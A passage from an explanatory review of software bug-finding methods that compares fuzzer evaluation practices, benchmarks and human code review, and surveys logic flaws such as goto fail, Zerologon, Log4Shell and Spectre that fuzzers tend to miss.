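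Sheng and colleagues used the system on 23 projects and sent the developers 42 bug reports. Developers confirmed or fixed 29 and rejected 2. Sheng and colleagues give a false-positive rate of 4.8%, which counts the 11 undecided reports as genuine. Among the decided reports, the rate is 6.5%, still far below 94%.

One of the bugs was in ICU, a library for handling text in many scripts. While analyzing the library, the model had recorded how a program creates, uses and deletes a certain object. If creation stopped early, the deletion code tried to free memory through pointers that the library had never set. The harness exposed the bug because it followed the whole sequence.

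Fuzzing's results therefore depend partly on understanding, whether a person or a model supplies it. But this understanding is easier to acquire than an auditor's. To find the NSS flaw by reading, an auditor had to notice that one copy operation lacked a length check. A harness author only had to know that programs decode certificates to verify them, and could then have reused the harness on every later version of NSS. This advantage largely disappears for flaws with no ready oracle, such as the delete parser's faulty permission check, because the harness author then has to supply the missing rule.

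## How should bug-finding tools be compared?

When a paper reports that fuzzer A found more bugs than fuzzer B, A's design may not be the reason. Differences in seeds and harnesses can easily outweigh differences between the fuzzers. Luck, running time, the choice of programs and the method of counting bugs also affect the result.

In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, George Klees and colleagues reviewed 32 papers from 2012 to 2018 that proposed improvements to fuzzing. They found problems in every paper's evaluation. To see whether such problems could lead to wrong conclusions, they ran more than 50,000 processor hours of experiments with AFL and AFLFast, the modified AFL that concentrates on rarely taken paths.

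### Luck

Two runs of the same fuzzer can give very different results. When Klees and colleagues tested nm, one AFL run produced just over 1,200 crashing inputs and one AFLFast run produced about 800. But over 30 runs, the median was 448 for AFL and 1,239 for AFLFast. Seventeen of the 32 fuzzing papers they reviewed didn't report the number of runs, which probably means there was only one.

For example, a developer could compare two tools by running each on the same program ten times, for 24 hours each time, and counting the distinct bugs found in each run.

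| Tool | Bugs found in each run, in order of size | Best run | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 15 | 15 | 5 |
| B | 6, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8, 9, 9, 10, 11 | 11 | 8 |

Comparing only the best runs favors A, although B usually finds more. Pairing every run of A with every run of B gives 100 comparisons, of which B wins 85, A wins 11, and 4 are ties. The Vargha-Delaney effect size, written Â₁₂, estimates the chance that a random run of B beats a random run of A, counting a tie as half a win. Here it is (85 + 2)/100 = 0.87, where 0.5 would mean no difference. *Explainable Fuzzer Evaluation* (Wolff, Böhme and Roychoudhury, 2022) gives 0.56, 0.64 and 0.71 as the usual thresholds for a small, medium and large effect.

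The Mann-Whitney test estimates how often luck would produce such a lopsided result if the tools performed equally well. It uses only the order of the 20 results, so A's lucky run would count the same if it had found 500 bugs instead of 15. Here the probability, called the p-value, is about 0.005, or one experiment in 200. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if the p-value is below 0.05. Neither the p-value nor the effect size measures how many more bugs a developer can expect to find. If one tool always found 101 bugs and the other always found 100, the effect size would be 1, the highest possible.

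The test needs enough runs. With three runs per tool, the six results can be ordered by tool in 20 ways, and in two of these one tool wins every comparison, so even a perfect separation has a p-value of 2/20 = 0.1. Schloegel, Bars and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, a later review of fuzzing research, give the example of one fuzzer that covers about 1,000 branches in each of three runs and another that covers about 1,200. The difference is obvious but not statistically significant. They recommend at least ten runs, and more when the fuzzers are close. Klees and colleagues found no significant difference between AFLFast and AFL on gif2png, an image converter, even with 30 runs and medians of 51 and 39 crashes.

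### Running time, seeds and programs

Which fuzzer finds more crashes can also change during a run. Starting from three valid seeds on nm, AFLFast had a median of 4 crashes after six hours and AFL had none. After 24 hours, AFL had 14 and AFLFast had 8. Both differences were statistically significant, so Klees and colleagues would have reached the opposite conclusion if they had stopped at six hours instead of 24.

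AFLFast's large lead on nm came from runs that started with an empty file. With a small compiled program as the seed, the medians were 24 for AFLFast and 23 for AFL. AFLFast also did better on three programs from binutils, the collection its developers had used to test it, but showed no significant advantage on FFmpeg or gif2png. Its developers' results, including the vulnerabilities it exposed much faster than AFL, are therefore good evidence about binutils but weak evidence about software in general.

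Wolff and colleagues changed the ranking of four fuzzers by changing only where the seeds came from. They measured how much of lcms, a colour-conversion library, each fuzzer covered. With seeds that libFuzzer had generated in earlier runs, AFL++ came first, followed by Entropic (a variant of libFuzzer), AFL and libFuzzer. With AFL's seeds, the order was Entropic, libFuzzer, AFL++ and AFL, and the chance that a run of AFL would beat a run of libFuzzer fell from 85% to below 1%. Wolff and colleagues suspect that a fuzzer is at a disadvantage when it starts from its own kind of seeds, perhaps because they already cover the code it reaches easily.

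### From crashes to bugs

AFL's count of "unique" crashes is known to be too high, but it was unclear by how much. Klees and colleagues measured this on cxxfilt, a tool that makes the names in compiled C++ programs readable. AFL and AFLFast had produced 57,142 supposedly unique crashing inputs for an old version. The researchers ran every input on 812 later versions and attributed two inputs to the same bug if they stopped causing an error after the same fix. Nine fixes accounted for nearly all the inputs.

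Stack hashing, another common method, groups crashes by the last few function calls before the failure. It produced 595 groups for the nine bugs, still 66 times too many. It can also lose bugs, because about 16% of the groups contained crashes from more than one bug. One of the nine bugs had only two crashing inputs, and both shared a group with a different bug, so a researcher who kept one input per group might have missed it.

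The method of counting affected how AFLFast compared with AFL on cxxfilt. AFLFast produced far more "unique" crashes (p ≈ 10⁻¹⁰) but was only slightly ahead in distinct bugs (p = 0.066).

### Whether practice improved

Schloegel and colleagues examined 150 fuzzing papers, chosen at random from 289 published at leading conferences between 2018 and 2023. Practice had improved somewhat. Only 14% of the papers left out the number of runs, compared with about half in the earlier review, and 37% tested statistically whether the new fuzzer was better, compared with none of the 32 earlier papers. These comparisons are rough because the two reviews selected papers differently. However, 55% of the later papers had an experiment with fewer than ten runs, and 22 papers used the Mann-Whitney test with five runs or fewer.

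Schloegel and colleagues also tried to reproduce the main claims of eight papers and could not fully reproduce any of them. They chose papers whose evaluations had caught their attention, so their result is weak evidence of how often fuzzing research in general fails to replicate. But some of the papers were prominent, and several had passed the conferences' checks of their code.

One was FuzzJIT, the fuzzer that puts generated JavaScript into a template designed to trigger the JIT compiler. Its paper reported 16% to 33% more coverage than Fuzzilli, but in the new tests FuzzJIT covered 2% to 12% less. Schloegel and colleagues suspect that the original comparison used an outdated version of Fuzzilli. They write that they couldn't check the bugs FuzzJIT had found because the paper did not specify the browser versions or computing resources.

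DARWIN, a fuzzer whose paper won a distinguished paper award, uses an evolutionary algorithm to choose which mutations to apply. When Schloegel and colleagues replaced these choices with random ones, coverage did not change significantly. Another fuzzer, MemLock, produced many more "unique" crashes than AFL on three programs, but its crashes came from three bugs, while AFL's came from four.

Many researchers instead count the CVE entries assigned to the new bugs they find. Schloegel and colleagues checked 339 entries claimed in 35 papers. Developers had fixed or acknowledged 43% of the bugs. They had ignored 20%, some in projects abandoned years earlier, and another 11% of the entries were invalid. The remaining 26% were still confidential, so the share of genuine vulnerabilities may be higher than 43%. In one case, six entries described the same bug.

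### Planted bugs

Evaluators can plant bugs in a program so that they know which bugs it contains. LAVA-M, a benchmark from 2016, consists of four small Unix utilities with planted bugs, including more than 2,000 in one program. Each bug produces an identifying message before the program crashes, so nobody has to remove duplicate crashes.

Planted bugs may not resemble real ones. All of LAVA-M's bugs belong to one artificial type, according to *Magma* (2020), and are triggered only by specific "magic values" in the input. The fuzzer Angora introduced a search method that changes the input in small steps to bring a branch condition closer to being true. Its developers expected this method to help, but a later analysis by Zeller and others, quoted by Wolff and colleagues, attributes Angora's success on LAVA-M mostly to an older technique it also used, copying the magic value out of the comparison.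 The benchmark results correctly showed that Angora could find these bugs, but were misleading about why. Schloegel and colleagues still found that 17% of the papers they reviewed used LAVA-M, sometimes only because earlier work had used it.

### Known bugs put back

Magma instead uses real bugs, which its developers restore by undoing the fixes in a recent version of the program. They also add code that records whether an input reaches a bug and whether it triggers the bug. In the invented parser, an input reaches the overflow when it makes the program copy text into the buffer, and triggers it when the length is above 64. The fuzzer must still detect the resulting error, and may need a sanitizer to do so.

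*The Impact of Magma* (Hazimeh, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) describes an updated version of Magma with 127 bugs in nine programs. In 24-hour tests, three fuzzers together reached 77 of the bugs but triggered only 43, which is further evidence that executing faulty code is often not enough to trigger a bug. AFL++ triggered 40, Honggfuzz 28, and libFuzzer, which nearly every OSS-Fuzz project uses, only 10. The paper gives one total for each fuzzer and no measure of how much it varied.

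A bug may become impossible to trigger when the code around it changes. Suppose the parser's developers fix the overflow with a check next to the copy, and later make the server reject every message with a length above 64 before it reaches the parser. Removing the first check would restore the faulty code but not the vulnerability, so fuzzers would lose points for missing a bug that no input could trigger.

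*In the Magma chamber* (2025) tested how often this happens, using 32 of Magma's vulnerabilities for which the researchers had an input that triggered the original bug. After they undid the fix in the latest version of each program, the input still triggered 17 of the bugs. They got nine more to trigger by also undoing other changes, but failed with the remaining six. About half of the changes that prevented triggering affected how the program checks or processes its input. A different input might still trigger some of the bugs that these inputs did not, so the number that are truly impossible to trigger could be lower.

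Hazimeh and colleagues found the same problem in Magma, where code changes had broken 57 of the previous version's 138 bugs. They added a way to collect inputs that would prove a bug can still be triggered. Even with such proof for every bug, Magma would contain only bugs that someone has already found, so a tool gets no credit for finding a kind that everyone else has overlooked.

### Coverage

FuzzBench, a benchmarking service from Google, compares fuzzers mainly by how much code they cover. Researchers can measure coverage on any program, including one with no known bugs, and it is a sensible measure because a fuzzer can't trigger a bug in code it never runs. Schloegel and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman as evidence that coverage correlates strongly with finding bugs but may still be a poor substitute for counting them.

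Across fuzzers, coverage can correlate strongly with the number of bugs found even when the fuzzer with the most coverage does not find the most bugs. Suppose one fuzzer covers 5,000 branches and finds 2 bugs, a second covers 9,900 and finds 11, and a third covers 10,000 and finds 9. Coverage can distinguish a good fuzzer from a poor one, but it is much less useful for choosing between two good ones.

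Good fuzzers often reach similar coverage. *SBFT Tool Competition 2023* (2023) describes a competition in which every fuzzer's coverage score on the image library libjpeg was within about 2% of the winner's. Coverage also doesn't always correlate strongly with the number of bugs found. *UNIFUZZ* (2020) compared the number of distinct bugs with the number of lines covered and found rank correlations mostly below 0.60, where 1 would mean that both measures always give the same order.

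More sensitive measures of coverage may not solve this. *TYPEFUZZ* (Wienand, Bernhard and Toffalini, 2026) changed Fuzzilli so that it also keeps programs that bring new types of data to particular places in V8's compilers. This increased the variety of types reaching those places by 37.5%. Preliminary tests found four bugs, all of which Fuzzilli's ordinary coverage feedback could also find. So far there is no evidence that the new measure helps, though four bugs are too few to rule it out.

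Mistakes in measuring coverage can also make a fuzzer look better than it is. FishFuzz, another of the eight fuzzers that Schloegel and colleagues examined, covered 1.69% more edges than AFL++ on cxxfilt. The lead had appeared to be 8.44% because FishFuzz's developers also counted edges inside the sanitizer's own checks, and only FishFuzz had saved inputs for reaching those edges.

Developers can also tune their tools to a popular benchmark. AFL++ went through more than 100 FuzzBench experiments in two years, and Wolff and colleagues mention concerns that its developers had tuned it to FuzzBench's programs. They also found that larger programs improve AFL++'s rank and worsen libFuzzer's, so the ranking depends partly on which programs are chosen. In one FuzzBench experiment with 11 fuzzers and 23 programs, most fuzzers had an average rank between 4.5 and 6.5, although individual programs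 often had clear winners. A developer with a particular program to test would therefore do better to try several fuzzers on it than to pick the overall winner.

### Mutation analysis

A fourth proposal, called mutation analysis, is to make many small changes to a program and count how many a fuzzer detects. Here the researcher mutates the program, not its input. In the invented parser, one mutation might shrink the buffer from 64 bytes to 32, and another might delete the check that the user has logged in. A fuzzer with a sanitizer would probably detect the first, because many more messages would overflow the buffer. It would not detect the second without an assertion, because the program would still run normally.

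*Systematic Assessment of Fuzzers using Mutation Analysis* (2022) argues that mutating a program gives a large and varied set of faults, some of them very hard to trigger, so fuzzers can't easily exhaust the set or adapt to it. The usual obstacle is computing time, because each changed program needs its own fuzzing run. The study reduced this time by testing several mutations together. The fuzzers detected only a small percentage of the mutations, partly because they failed to trigger them and partly because they could recognise little besides crashes. Mutation analysis therefore tests a fuzzer's oracle (its means of recognising a fault) as well as its search, whereas coverage doesn't test the oracle. But the faults are artificial, like those in LAVA-M, so a tool that detects more of them won't necessarily find more real bugs.

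### When the tool may have read the answers

Language models add another problem, because their training data may include a benchmark's bugs. Of the 118 bugs in Magma's first version, 112 have public CVE entries, and the fixes are public too. Suppose Magma's developers remove a length check from libpng. A model that has memorized the current version of libpng might spot the missing check without working out why the program needs it. It would score well on Magma but might do much worse on unfamiliar code. A fuzzer can't benefit this way unless its seed inputs already trigger the bug, as they did for three of Magma's PHP bugs.

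Evaluators can check for such contamination by comparing a model's results on bugs published before and after its training data ends. If it does much worse on the newer bugs, it may have memorized the older ones, though the newer bugs could also be harder.

Counting only previously unknown bugs avoids the problem. For example, a model can't have learned of the slice-counter flaw in FFmpeg from a bug report in its training data if nobody had reported it. But without a list of the unknown bugs, we can't tell how many the model missed, and the CVE figures suggest that researchers' own counts of new bugs need checking.

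Klees and colleagues recommended regular competitions on programs the tools' developers have not seen. They wanted to discourage tuning fuzzers to a benchmark, but unseen programs would also make it harder for a model to rely on memory. They mention Rode0day, a recurring competition whose organisers automatically plant new bugs each time. A tool could still learn to recognise the pattern the planting software leaves.

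## Who finds more when people and tools examine the same code?

Long before coverage-guided fuzzing existed, researchers compared people who read code with people who run it. Myers (1978), in *A controlled experiment in program testing and code walkthroughs/inspections*, had 59 experienced professionals test a small program with seven methods. One of these, the walkthrough, in which a group goes through the source code together, was as effective at finding errors as the methods that involved running the program. The best results, in both errors found and cost, came from pairs who tested the program separately and then pooled their findings. Myers also found huge differences between individuals, so a comparison between one reader and one tester is weak evidence about their methods.

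### Reading against hand-made tests

Basili and Selby (1985), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, gave 42 students and 32 professional programmers a set of small programs, none longer than 365 lines. The four programs contained 34 faults, many of them the original programmers' own mistakes. Each person tested three programs, using a different method for each:

- Code readers had the source code and the specification but could not run the program. They worked out what each small part did, combined the parts into a description of the whole program, and compared it with the specification.
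- Functional testers had the specification and could run the program but did not see its code. They tried typical inputs and inputs at the limits of what the specification allowed.
- Structural testers had the code and wrote inputs until every statement, or nearly every one, had run. Only then did they get the specification, so that they could check the outputs.

One program managed lists of numbers. Its function `FIRST` should return the first number in a list, or 0 if the list is empty, but it also returned 0 for a list of one number. A reader could notice that the code checked for "one or fewer" instead of "none". A functional tester would probably try a list of one number, because that is the shortest list that isn't empty. A structural tester could run every statement in the function with an empty list and a list of two numbers, get the right answer both times, and miss the fault.

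The table shows the average number of faults that each person found in a program.

| Group | Code reading | Functional testing | Structural testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students, 1982 | 4.10 | 4.45 | 3.28 |
| 13 students, 1983 | 3.00 | 3.77 | 3.08 |
| 32 professionals, 1984 | 5.09 | 4.47 | 3.25 |

The professionals found significantly more faults by reading than by testing, although most of their experience was with functional testing and they believed it was the most effective method. They also found faults faster by reading, at 3.33 an hour compared with 1.84 and 1.82 for the two kinds of testing. The students' results don't confirm this advantage. The first group did equally well with reading and functional testing, the second group showed no significant differences between methods, and neither group found faults significantly faster with any one method.

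Some features of the experiment made reading look worse than it was. The programs had no comments, and a reader who found a fault also knew where it was in the code, while a tester had only seen a wrong output and would have needed more time to find the cause. On the other hand, the professionals read the list program especially quickly, which raised their average speed. Basili and Selby also mention two other experiments that were less favourable to reading. William Hetzel's found reading inferior to functional testing, and Myers calculated that group reviews cost more for what they found.

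Each method was better at finding some kinds of fault. Readers found about 47% of the faults in which one part of a program relied on a wrong assumption about something outside it, compared with 31% for functional testers and 25% for structural testers. In one such fault, which resembled the slice-number flaw in FFmpeg, the program being tested used the key "ZZZ" to mark the end of its input, so it ignored a genuine record with that key and every record after it. Functional testers did best on faults that sent the program down the wrong branch, finding about two thirds of them.

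The testers' inputs made 68% of the faults visible in the output, but the testers noticed only about 70% of those. After each session, the professionals estimated on average that they had found 75% of a program's faults, when they had found 50%. The readers' estimates were the most accurate, while the functional testers' estimates had no relation to how many faults they had found.

People chose all the test inputs in this experiment, so it didn't compare reading with fuzzing. A fuzzer could have run millions of inputs on each program, but most of the 34 faults produced wrong output rather than a crash, so it would have missed them unless someone had written assertions.

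### A reviewer and a scanner

In *Exploring the Relationship Between Web Application Development Tools and Security* (2011), Finifter and Wagner compared a human reviewer with an automated tool. Nine professional teams had each spent up to 30 hours writing the same web application, a small community site, for a programming contest. Finifter read the code of all nine versions and confirmed each suspected vulnerability by building a working attack. The researchers then tested the versions with Burp Suite Pro, a black-box scanner that attacks a running website.

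The review found 71 vulnerabilities and the scanner found 39. They had only 19 in common, so the total was 91. The scanner did better at finding reflected cross-site scripting, where a site sends an attacker's script straight back in its reply, because the scanner can look for its own script in that reply. The review found more stored cross-site scripting, where the site saves the script and runs it later in another user's browser, and more ways around login and permission checks. Only the review found that some versions stored passwords insecurely, which a black-box tool has little chance of detecting.

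Finifter's review missed 20 vulnerabilities that the scanner found. Eight of them resembled flaws he had found elsewhere in the same version, so he knew how to recognize them but overlooked them. Another eight were in ready-made framework code that he had not read. He may have lacked the knowledge to find the remaining four.

Finifter reviewed roughly 21,000 lines of code in about 26 hours and found 2.7 vulnerabilities an hour. That rate is much higher than a reviewer could expect in mature software, because these were new programs written in a hurry by teams that had no special instructions about security. The study also had only one reviewer, and another might have found a very different number.

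### One method, two very different results

Austin and Williams compared people and tools in a 2011 study, which they extended in 2013, and their results strongly favoured the tools. On OpenEMR, a medical records system, a black-box scanner found 71 vulnerabilities per hour of work and static analysis found 32. People who attacked the running system by hand found about half a vulnerability per hour, whether they followed a written plan or tried whatever occurred to them.

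*Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?* (Elder, Zahan and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison on OpenMRS, another medical records system with almost 4 million lines of code. Williams also worked on this study. The researchers used two scanners and two static analysis tools. The planned manual tests followed a standard security checklist, and 62 students did the exploratory testing. The table gives the preprint's figures. The last column comes from student teams who tried every method as coursework.

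| Method | Vulnerabilities | More severe | Found by no other method | Per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned manual tests | 37 | 32 | 11 | 0.69 |
| Exploratory manual tests | 185 | 165 | 157 | 2.22 |
| Black-box scanners | 23 | 17 | 13 | 0.55 |
| Static analysis | 823 | 142 | 822 | 1.17 |

Elder and colleagues used a third static analysis tool in the published version, so its counts may differ.

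In the first study, the scanner looked more than a hundred times as productive as people, but the scanners in the second study came last. The main reason may be how the researchers counted vulnerabilities. A scanner can report the same weakness on every page where it appears. In the later study, the scanners produced 787 correct alerts from 23 vulnerabilities, or about 34 alerts each. Austin and Williams seem to have counted nearly every correct alert as a separate vulnerability. If their alerts were equally repetitive, the 732 vulnerabilities that their scanner found in two systems would shrink to about 21. Elder and colleagues suspect something like this but can't confirm it, because the earlier papers don't include their counting rules.

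Static analysis has a similar problem. The two tools reported 233 functions in OpenMRS that did too little to restrict incoming requests, which could help another website send requests in a logged-in user's name. They rated each one a serious vulnerability, while a scanner reported the system's general lack of protection against such requests once, as low severity. Elder and colleagues counted the 233 reports separately but moved them to the less severe group. The human testers' total may also be inflated, since 100 of the 185 vulnerabilities found through exploratory testing were cross-site scripting.

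The time needed to check false alarms can also change the result. In the earlier study, 7,624 of the static analysis tool's 9,140 alerts (83%) were false. In the later one, only 20 of 962 were. But one of the newer scanners raised 2,597 false alarms among 2,862 alerts. Nearly all of these false alarms came from a single rule, which someone who understood the application could have switched off.

### How the measure changes the winner

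Static analysis found by far the most vulnerabilities in OpenMRS, but exploratory testing found the largest number of severe ones, 165 compared with 142 for static analysis. The two methods took unequal effort. In exploratory testing, 62 people found 185 vulnerabilities in total, about three each, while static analysis needed only two tools and a few researchers to check the alerts.

The students found nearly twice as many vulnerabilities per hour with exploratory testing as with static analysis. But when the researchers applied static analysis to the whole system, they found an estimated 18 to 32 vulnerabilities per hour, many times the students' rate. Static analysis therefore probably finds more per hour than exploratory testing when experienced people use it on a large program, at least if minor vulnerabilities count. The scanners were still slow when the researchers used them, finding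 no more than 1.8 vulnerabilities per hour.

None of these studies gives a monetary cost per vulnerability. Finifter and Wagner say scanning costs little compared with a review, so the scanner may have been cheaper per vulnerability even though it found fewer. They recommend that organisations which can afford a review use both. The Csmith paper puts the cost of finding a compiler bug at under $1,000, but nobody measured what it would have cost to find the same bugs by reading GCC.

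A team that already uses one method most needs to know how many flaws a second would add. In Finifter's study, a scanner would have added 20 vulnerabilities to the 71 found by review, and a review would have added 52 to the scanner's 39. The overlap was even smaller in OpenMRS, where static analysis found only one of the vulnerabilities that the other three methods found. Static analysis therefore could not replace those methods, nor could they replace it.

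### Estimating how many flaws remain

The overlap between two methods can also give an estimate of how many flaws both missed. Suppose a reader finds 40 bugs in a program, a tester finds 30, and 10 are on both lists. The reader found 10 of the tester's 30 bugs, or one third. If the reader also found one third of all the bugs in the program, the total must be 3 × 40 = 120. In general, the estimate is

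total = (found by the first × found by the second) / found by both

The two people found 60 different bugs, so about 60 remain. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking some fish and checking how many of the next catch have marks.

The estimate assumes that the reader is equally likely to find a bug whether or not the tester found it. This is rarely true in practice. The table describes two invented programs that would both produce the counts above.

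| Program | Bugs it contains | Reader finds | Tester finds | Both find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 easy | 18 | 20 | 9 |
| A | 220 hard | 22 | 10 | 1 |
| B | 45 memory errors | 15 | 30 | 10 |
| B | 35 permission flaws | 25 | 0 | 0 |

Program A contains 260 bugs, more than twice the estimate. Both people were much more likely to find easy bugs than hard ones, so their lists overlapped a lot and the search looked more complete than it was. Program B contains only 80 bugs. The tester had no oracle for permission flaws and so could not find any, which made the overlap small and the estimate too high.

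Finifter and Wagner's results show how much this matters. For all nine versions together, the formula gives 71 × 39 / 19, or about 146 vulnerabilities, of which 55 would still be undiscovered. But 18 of the 19 shared vulnerabilities were in one version, which had no protection against cross-site scripting. For that version alone, the estimate is 35. In the other eight, the review found 41 vulnerabilities, the scanner found 18, and they shared only one, which gives an estimate of 738. One more shared vulnerability would halve that estimate, so it is nearly useless. It is probably also too high, because the scanner found some vulnerabilities in framework code that Finifter did not read.

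For OpenMRS, the formula gives an implausible estimate. Exploratory testing found 185 vulnerabilities, static analysis found 823, and they had one in common, so the estimate would be 152,255. The overlap is probably small because the two methods find different kinds of flaw. Overlap is more informative when two people or tools search for the same kinds of flaw, although they are then likely to find the same easy ones, as in program A.

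### Project Zero's discoveries

TechTarget's *Google wants Project Zero to be part of an open alliance* (2019) reports figures that Ben Hawkes, then the leader of Google's Project Zero, gave at a conference. The team, made up of experts who look for flaws in important software, had disclosed more than 1,600 vulnerabilities in its first five years. It found 54.2% of its bugs by manual review, which includes reading machine code, and 37.2% by fuzzing. If these shares apply to all 1,600, manual review found about 870 and fuzzing about 600.

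This is good evidence that skilled people can find hundreds of serious vulnerabilities by reading code, but much weaker evidence that reading works better than fuzzing. The researchers chose their own targets and could drop a project that wasn't working, so someone good at reading code could choose programs where reading was likely to work well. The team also wanted to imitate real attackers rather than find as many bugs as possible. If a program's makers had already fuzzed it heavily, many of the bugs that fuzzing finds easily would have been fixed before Project Zero started.

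Hawkes did not give the hours spent on each method, so the shares can't be converted into bugs found per hour. The methods may also overlap. Hawkes described much of the team's fuzzing as "bespoke, artisanal", with researchers devising new ways to generate inputs and improve coverage instead of running existing tools. According to Dark Reading's *Project Zero Turns 5* (2019), two researchers used both manual review and fuzzing to find most of the team's more than 200 bugs in Adobe Flash.

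### Do fuzzers find far more bugs?

The best evidence that tools find more flaws than people is the total from automated services. OSS-Fuzz had found over 13,000 vulnerabilities by May 2025, or about 1,500 a year, while Project Zero disclosed about 320 a year. No team of readers has come close to the OSS-Fuzz total, so fuzzing has very likely removed more bugs from the world's software than human reading has.

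The totals don't support the stronger claim that fuzzing finds more bugs than a person would in the same program, or more for the same money. OSS-Fuzz works on many projects that may never have had a careful audit, and the difference in totals reflects how little it costs to run a fuzzer on another project as well as how good the fuzzer is at finding bugs. The controlled studies don't support the claim either. Reading did at least as well as testing in Basili and Selby's experiment, and found nearly twice as many vulnerabilities as the scanner in Finifter and Wagner's. Tools beat people by a factor of a hundred in only one study, which probably counted many vulnerabilities more than once.

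But the controlled studies can't refute the claim, because none included a coverage-guided fuzzer. The web applications were written in languages such as Java, Perl and PHP, which prevent most of the memory errors that fuzzers are best at finding. A fairer test would give several auditors and several fuzzing specialists the same unfamiliar C libraries and the same budget, and count distinct vulnerabilities by severity. The budget would have to cover the time specialists spend writing harnesses and the time auditors spend proving their suspicions.

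## Which flaws do people find that fuzzers miss?

A fuzzer can trigger a flaw and still miss it because it has no way to detect that the result is wrong. The invented parser's permission check is one example, and this happens in several ways in real software.

| Why the fuzzer notices nothing | Example | What the fuzzer would observe |
|---|---|---|
| The program accepts something it should reject | Apple's "goto fail" | A successful connection |
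| The program correctly follows a flawed specification | Zerologon | A successful login |
| Each component works, but the combination is dangerous | Log4Shell | An ordinary log entry |
| Nobody had thought of the property | Spectre | The right answer |

In 2016, before language models could find logic flaws by reading code, Adams and colleagues wrote that fuzzing and static analysis could not find abstract logical flaws. In their experience, finding one usually took a thorough understanding of how the whole program behaves.

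### Goto fail

When a phone connects to a secure website, it has to verify a digital signature to make sure that it has reached the real site. In February 2014, Apple fixed a mistake in its code for this step, which in simplified form looked like this:

```
error = process the first part of the message
if error: goto fail
error = process the second part of the message
if error: goto fail
goto fail
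error = verify the signature
fail: return error
```

The fifth line is an accidental copy. It always runs, so the program skips the verification and returns the value already in `error`, which is "no error". A fuzzer could have sent thousands of forged signatures, and the phone would have accepted every one without crashing.

Wheeler (2014), in *How to Prevent the next Heartbleed*, blames one-sided testing. Apple tested that the library accepted valid certificates, but not that it rejected certain kinds of invalid ones. He recommends negative testing, in which developers write tests using inputs that the program should reject, with at least one test for every rule in the specification. A coverage report would also have helped by listing the verification line as never executed. In its announcement, Apple did not explain who had found the flaw or how, so the case is better evidence of a gap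 in testing than of the value of reading code.

### Zerologon

Computers on a Windows network use the Netlogon protocol to prove their identity to the server that manages the network's accounts. Each computer calculates an eight-byte value from a secret it shares with the server. An attacker who doesn't know the secret should have only a one in 2⁶⁴ (about 18 billion billion) chance of guessing the value.

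Netlogon calculates the value with a standard cipher, AES, in an unusual mode that is secure only if each message starts from a new random number, but Microsoft's specification fixed this number at zero. In *Zerologon*, Tervoort (2020) worked out that, as a result, a message of all zeros encrypts to all zeros for one key in 256. An attacker could use this to impersonate any computer on the network, including the server itself.

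Tervoort, of the security firm Secura, examined Netlogon because he did not know of any published audit of it. He first looked for ways to attack a connection by intercepting its traffic, and found a less serious flaw. He noticed the fixed starting number later, when he studied the login step more closely. He found no literature on the effects of this mistake in such an obscure mode, so he had to devise the attacks himself.

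A fuzzer would have treated a login without the secret as a normal run. Differential testing would not have helped, because two servers that followed the specification would have given the same result. A static analysis tool could have flagged the fixed number, but only if someone had given it the rule that starting numbers must be random.

Microsoft's fix blocked Tervoort's attack but left the misuse of the cipher in place. *Onelogon*, a 2026 paper from Ruhr University Bochum, describes a way around the fix that lets an attacker with an ordinary account on the network take over a vulnerable account in about 30 minutes. The fixed software would have passed a test that only repeated Tervoort's attack.

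### Log4Shell

Log4j is a library that Java programs use to keep logs. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), Log4j's developers accepted a volunteer's contribution in 2013 that let the library look up values through JNDI, a Java service for fetching objects by name. JNDI can fetch objects from other computers, and Log4j performed lookups it found in the text it was logging. Programs often log text from strangers, such as the name in a failed login. A stranger could therefore make a server fetch and run hostile code by sending it text that contained a lookup.

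Someone auditing Log4j alone might assume that the text it logs came from the program's own developers, while an auditor of the program would hardly expect a logging library to execute instructions in a user name. Adams and colleagues similarly argue that researchers who studied one program in isolation could not have seen an older kind of attack on Windows.

An engineer at Alibaba Cloud reported the Log4Shell flaw in November 2021. Apparently, few people had been examining Log4j's code before then. In The Record's *The Apache Log4j team talks about the Log4Shell patching process*, a team member recalls that many people suddenly started examining it and found further problems, some unrelated to Log4Shell.

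Google responded by using its OSS-Fuzz service to fuzz Log4j continuously. Google's *Improving OSS-Fuzz and Jazzer to catch Log4Shell* (2021) also reports that the company Code Intelligence had extended its fuzzer, Jazzer, to detect remote JNDI lookups. The detector raises an alarm when the fuzzer's input controls the address of a lookup, even if the program keeps running normally.

Meumertzheim (2022) reports in *Fuzzing Java with Jazzer* that Jazzer found Log4Shell in 284 seconds with this detector. The harness only passed the fuzzer's text to Log4j's error-logging function, apart from some code to speed it up. Meumertzheim, who works on Jazzer, warns that his team had the benefit of hindsight. They also had to improve how Jazzer tracks certain comparisons, and the method works only when Log4j itself is being fuzzed.

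Jazzer has similar detectors for other common Java vulnerabilities, such as input that ends up in a command to the operating system. Meumertzheim argues that because fuzzers are good at exploring programs, they only need a way to notice vulnerabilities when they happen. That fits Log4Shell but is too optimistic in general. The fuzzers run on libwebp had a suitable detector but never produced the input that triggers the flaw.

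### Spectre

Modern processors save time by guessing which way a branch will go and running ahead. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the results, so the program still gives the right answer. But the discarded work may have loaded data into the cache, a small, fast memory, and another program can work out what was loaded by timing its own memory accesses. In 2017, several researchers, including Jann Horn of Project Zero, independently realised that attackers could use these traces to read secrets. They published the attack, called Spectre, in January 2018.

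Processor manuals defined the result of each instruction but not what traces it might leave in the cache, so the processors would have passed even a perfect test of everything in the manuals.

Once researchers understood the problem, they could write down the missing promise. Revizor, a tool published in 2022, tests a processor against a contract that specifies what a program may reveal through the cache. The contract might allow a program to reveal the addresses it uses when it runs in the normal order, but nothing from work that the processor later discards. Revizor then does roughly this:

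```
repeat:
    program = a short random program
    a, b = two inputs that should leave the same traces under the contract
    run program on a and on b, and record the traces in the cache
    if the traces differ: report a possible leak
```

Revizor does differential testing with one processor and two inputs. It does not need the processor's internal design, and it detected Spectre and some previously unreported variants. However, nobody would have written the contract it tests against without first realising that work the processor discards can leak secrets.

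### Heartbleed

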